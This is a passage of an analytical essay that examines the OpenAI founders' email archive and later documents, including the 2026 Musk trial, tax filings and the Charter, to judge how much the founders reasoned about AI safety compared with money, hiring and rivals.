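The public drafts are poor evidence of how the founders made decisions. People have to explain why their organisation is good for the world when they write for the press, but not when they choose a supplier or a corporate structure.

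Nine of the 15 messages come from the first year, the last of them Musk's statement of 27 April 2016. The next is Zilis's memo of 28 August 2017. The 19 messages in between include the negotiations for cheap computing from Microsoft, Sutskever's case for spending billions and the first plans for a for-profit company. In the archive, the founders decided they needed a company without writing down how it would affect safety.

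When OpenAI negotiated a computing deal with Microsoft, Musk tried to protect OpenAI's independence, but he wrote about its image rather than what Microsoft might do with powerful AI. In September 2016 Altman sent him Microsoft's offer of $60 million worth of computing for $10 million. Musk replied that it made him feel "nauseous", because OpenAI would have to promote Microsoft's products. He wanted no contract, so that either side could leave at any time. Microsoft soon offered a deal without the promotion, and Musk accepted as long as Microsoft didn't use it in "active messaging".

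The founders also rarely answered each other's safety arguments in writing. Musk replied "Agree on all" to Altman's plan for five people to govern AGI, and "Sounds good" to Brockman's theory of many AIs checking one another. When Altman proposed the consent rule, Musk wrote back about the lab's legal structure and pay. Only Hassabis's warning about openness drew a written reply to its argument. Sutskever sent that reply to his co-founders, and the archive contains no answer to Hassabis himself.

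The correspondence doesn't show anyone testing an argument, finding a weakness in it and changing a plan as a result. The closest case is the email about an "AGI dictatorship", in which Sutskever and Brockman reconsidered terms they had almost accepted. Musk's short replies don't prove that he ignored the arguments, since he often preferred to talk by phone.

### Money, hiring, computers and rivals

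About 40 of the 85 messages discuss money, including pay, fundraising and shares. About 20 discuss hiring, with nearly as many on computing power and on rivals. These counts are looser than the one for safety because they include any substantial mention.

Almost as many messages contain reasoning about safety as discuss rivals or computers, but the safety reasoning is much shorter and less detailed. Sutskever's explanation of why OpenAI should become less open takes fewer than 120 words. Brockman's email about salaries, sent seven weeks later, was several times as long. He compared offers from DeepMind, Facebook, Google and Apple, explained how he discounted stock that employees couldn't yet sell, and asked Musk four numbered questions.

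Some of this imbalance is normal. Managers have to set salaries by a deadline, but nobody in 2016 had to decide how to control an AGI that didn't exist. Most hospital managers probably write more emails about staffing than about why saving patients matters. The imbalance reflects badly on the founders mainly where a decision about money was also a decision about safety, such as when they chose who would own and control the company.

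### Did the founders discuss the consequences elsewhere?

Readers of the archive have disagreed about how to interpret what is missing from it. One inferred that at this level there is no meeting where people rationally discuss the consequences of what they are doing, and that everyone is "flying by the seat of their pants". He based this partly on leaked emails from other powerful people, in which he had found no minutes of such discussions, later references to them or requests to hold one.

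Another reader called this overstated. He said Musk and Altman had both read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about the dangers of AI that far exceeds human ability, and had each met Bostrom at least once in 2015. He added that Altman had published thoughtful posts about AGI that year, and that the founders had clearly held long discussions from the lab's earliest days.

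The archive supports the second reader on one point, because it contains references to earlier conversations. In June 2015 Altman mentions "the regulation letter" as something Musk already knows about. In January 2018 Brockman refers to the "fig leaf" of safety work that Musk had "noted in other institutions", so Musk had criticised other organisations' safety efforts before. Sutskever and Brockman also remind Musk that he had told them he didn't want to control the final AGI, and they ask all four founders to meet that day.

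But someone can read about a danger without working out whether their own plan makes it worse. Altman's blog posts show that he had thought about how AI could kill people, but not that he and Musk had examined whether a second laboratory would make Google hurry. A third reader thought *Superintelligence* made clear thinking harder, because it draws many distinctions and makes few claims.

These founders evidently did talk about consequences, so the first reader's conclusion is too strong. The narrower claim that they never had a sustained discussion of whether OpenAI should exist is harder to rebut, because the published messages contain no such discussion and nobody has produced notes of one.

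### What the lawsuit left out

The archive probably understates how much the founders discussed safety, since the dispute was about a charity, a contract and money. Musk's lawyers had some reason to include emails about controlling AI, because he said he founded OpenAI to develop AGI safely. But promises about profit mattered more to his claims.

The judge's limits on the trial also kept safety out of the record in 2026. They can't explain what is missing from the archive, because it contains nothing released after December 2024. ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) quotes the judge, Gonzalez Rogers, telling the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." She warned them not to get "sidetracked". TechRadar reported an exchange that included the warning that "we all could die as a result of artificial intelligence".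 She quickly stopped it and told Musk's lawyer Steven Molo to keep to the issue at trial.

OpenAI also wanted to narrow the subject, and before the trial it asked the judge to block testimony from Musk's expert witness, Stuart Russell, according to Local News Matters. Russell did testify, at $5,000 an hour. He told the jury about discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and chatbot users who became psychotic, ABC News reported. He also said that the "winner take all" struggle over AI was a threat to humanity, because the first company to develop AGI would have a large and growing advantage. The founders had a similar worry about Google, but Russell was giving an expert's opinion and couldn't say what they had thought in 2015.

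Musk still expressed some of his views in court. He testified to "extreme concerns" about AI and said he had worried it would be "a double-edged sword", an image he had also used in his statement to the New York Times ten years earlier. Protesters against both Musk and Altman regularly gathered outside the courthouse, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported.

Documents released later added some safety reasoning, such as Altman's "second key" for dangerous releases. Safety procedures also came up when witnesses described Altman's removal in 2023, because his honesty about them was relevant to his credibility. Neither addition includes much about the technical side of safety.

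### The safety team

Other people at OpenAI were working on technical safety, but the archive includes no messages from them. On 21 January 2018 Altman told Musk that he had spoken to some members of the company's safety team about the planned coin offering, and that they had "a lot of concerns" about "possible unintended effects in the future". He planned to ask the whole staff for their views the next day and to stress that the matter was confidential.

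This message is the clearest sign in the archive of safety staff trying to influence a business decision. Altman didn't explain what they feared, so it isn't included in the count. OpenAI dropped the plan, and the team may have helped stop it. But when Musk rejected the idea ten days later, he cited OpenAI's credibility.

Three months later Zilis told Musk that the rapid improvement of OpenAI's Dota program was apparently making people inside the company worry that AGI would arrive sooner than they had thought. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI described a staff of around 100 working on capabilities, safety and policy. The safety staff's emails would presumably contain much of the technical reasoning that this correspondence lacks.

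That would correct the picture of OpenAI more than that of its founders. The founders made the decisions about money, structure and control that appear in the archive. If the safety team had strong arguments that rarely reached the people choosing the company's structure, a low count of safety arguments would still describe the founders accurately.

### The 2016 tax return and the Charter

One check on the emails is OpenAI's *Form 990* (2017), the tax return that the nonprofit filed for 2016. According to Fortune (2026), which compared the mission statements in OpenAI's filings over the years, OpenAI said in the return that it wanted "to help the world build safe AI technology" and to spread the benefits widely. So safety was part of its official purpose while its founders were writing little about safety to one another. But the statement gives no reason or method, so it wouldn't count as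 safety reasoning under the rule used for the emails.

Fortune also quotes a sceptic who points out that neither OpenAI's foundation nor its company currently mentions safety in its mission. He thinks this will make it hard to hold their boards accountable for safety. OpenAI could answer that AGI can't benefit all of humanity unless it is safe. His point still matters because OpenAI agreed in 2025 that its directors would consider only the mission when deciding safety questions, and a vague mission leaves them more room to interpret it.

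The Charter is a better test because it contains reasoning. Altman sent Musk a draft on 2 April 2018, and Musk replied 51 minutes later, "Sounds fine." The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) covered the published version on 10 April. The draft had defined AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable "creative work". OpenAI removed the word "creative" before publication but left the section on long-term safety unchanged.

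OpenAI wrote in its introduction to the Charter that the document reflected two years of refining its strategy, with feedback from "many people internal and external to OpenAI". The archive contains only two emails about the Charter, one from Altman and one from Musk. If OpenAI's description is even roughly right, almost all of that discussion is missing. This is the strongest evidence that people at OpenAI talked about safety more than the emails show.

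Brockman's "better red than dead" argument for letting a rival win gained conditions when it became public. In the Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it only if that project was "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

Brockman's version covered any rival, but the public promise covered only rivals OpenAI approved of, apparently by its own judgment. The founders feared Google because they distrusted the people who would control its AGI. They could easily have decided that Google didn't qualify, so the promise was weakest in the race that worried them most. One reasonable argument for the condition is that helping a reckless project could make a disaster more likely. But OpenAI could stop racing a rival without helping it, and it didn't promise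 to do that for rivals it disapproved of.

In the draft announcement of March 2019, OpenAI described itself as "willing to merge with a value-aligned organization", even if investors got nothing. The new principles it published in April 2026 leave out the promise to stop competing with such an organization and assist it, according to Index.vn.
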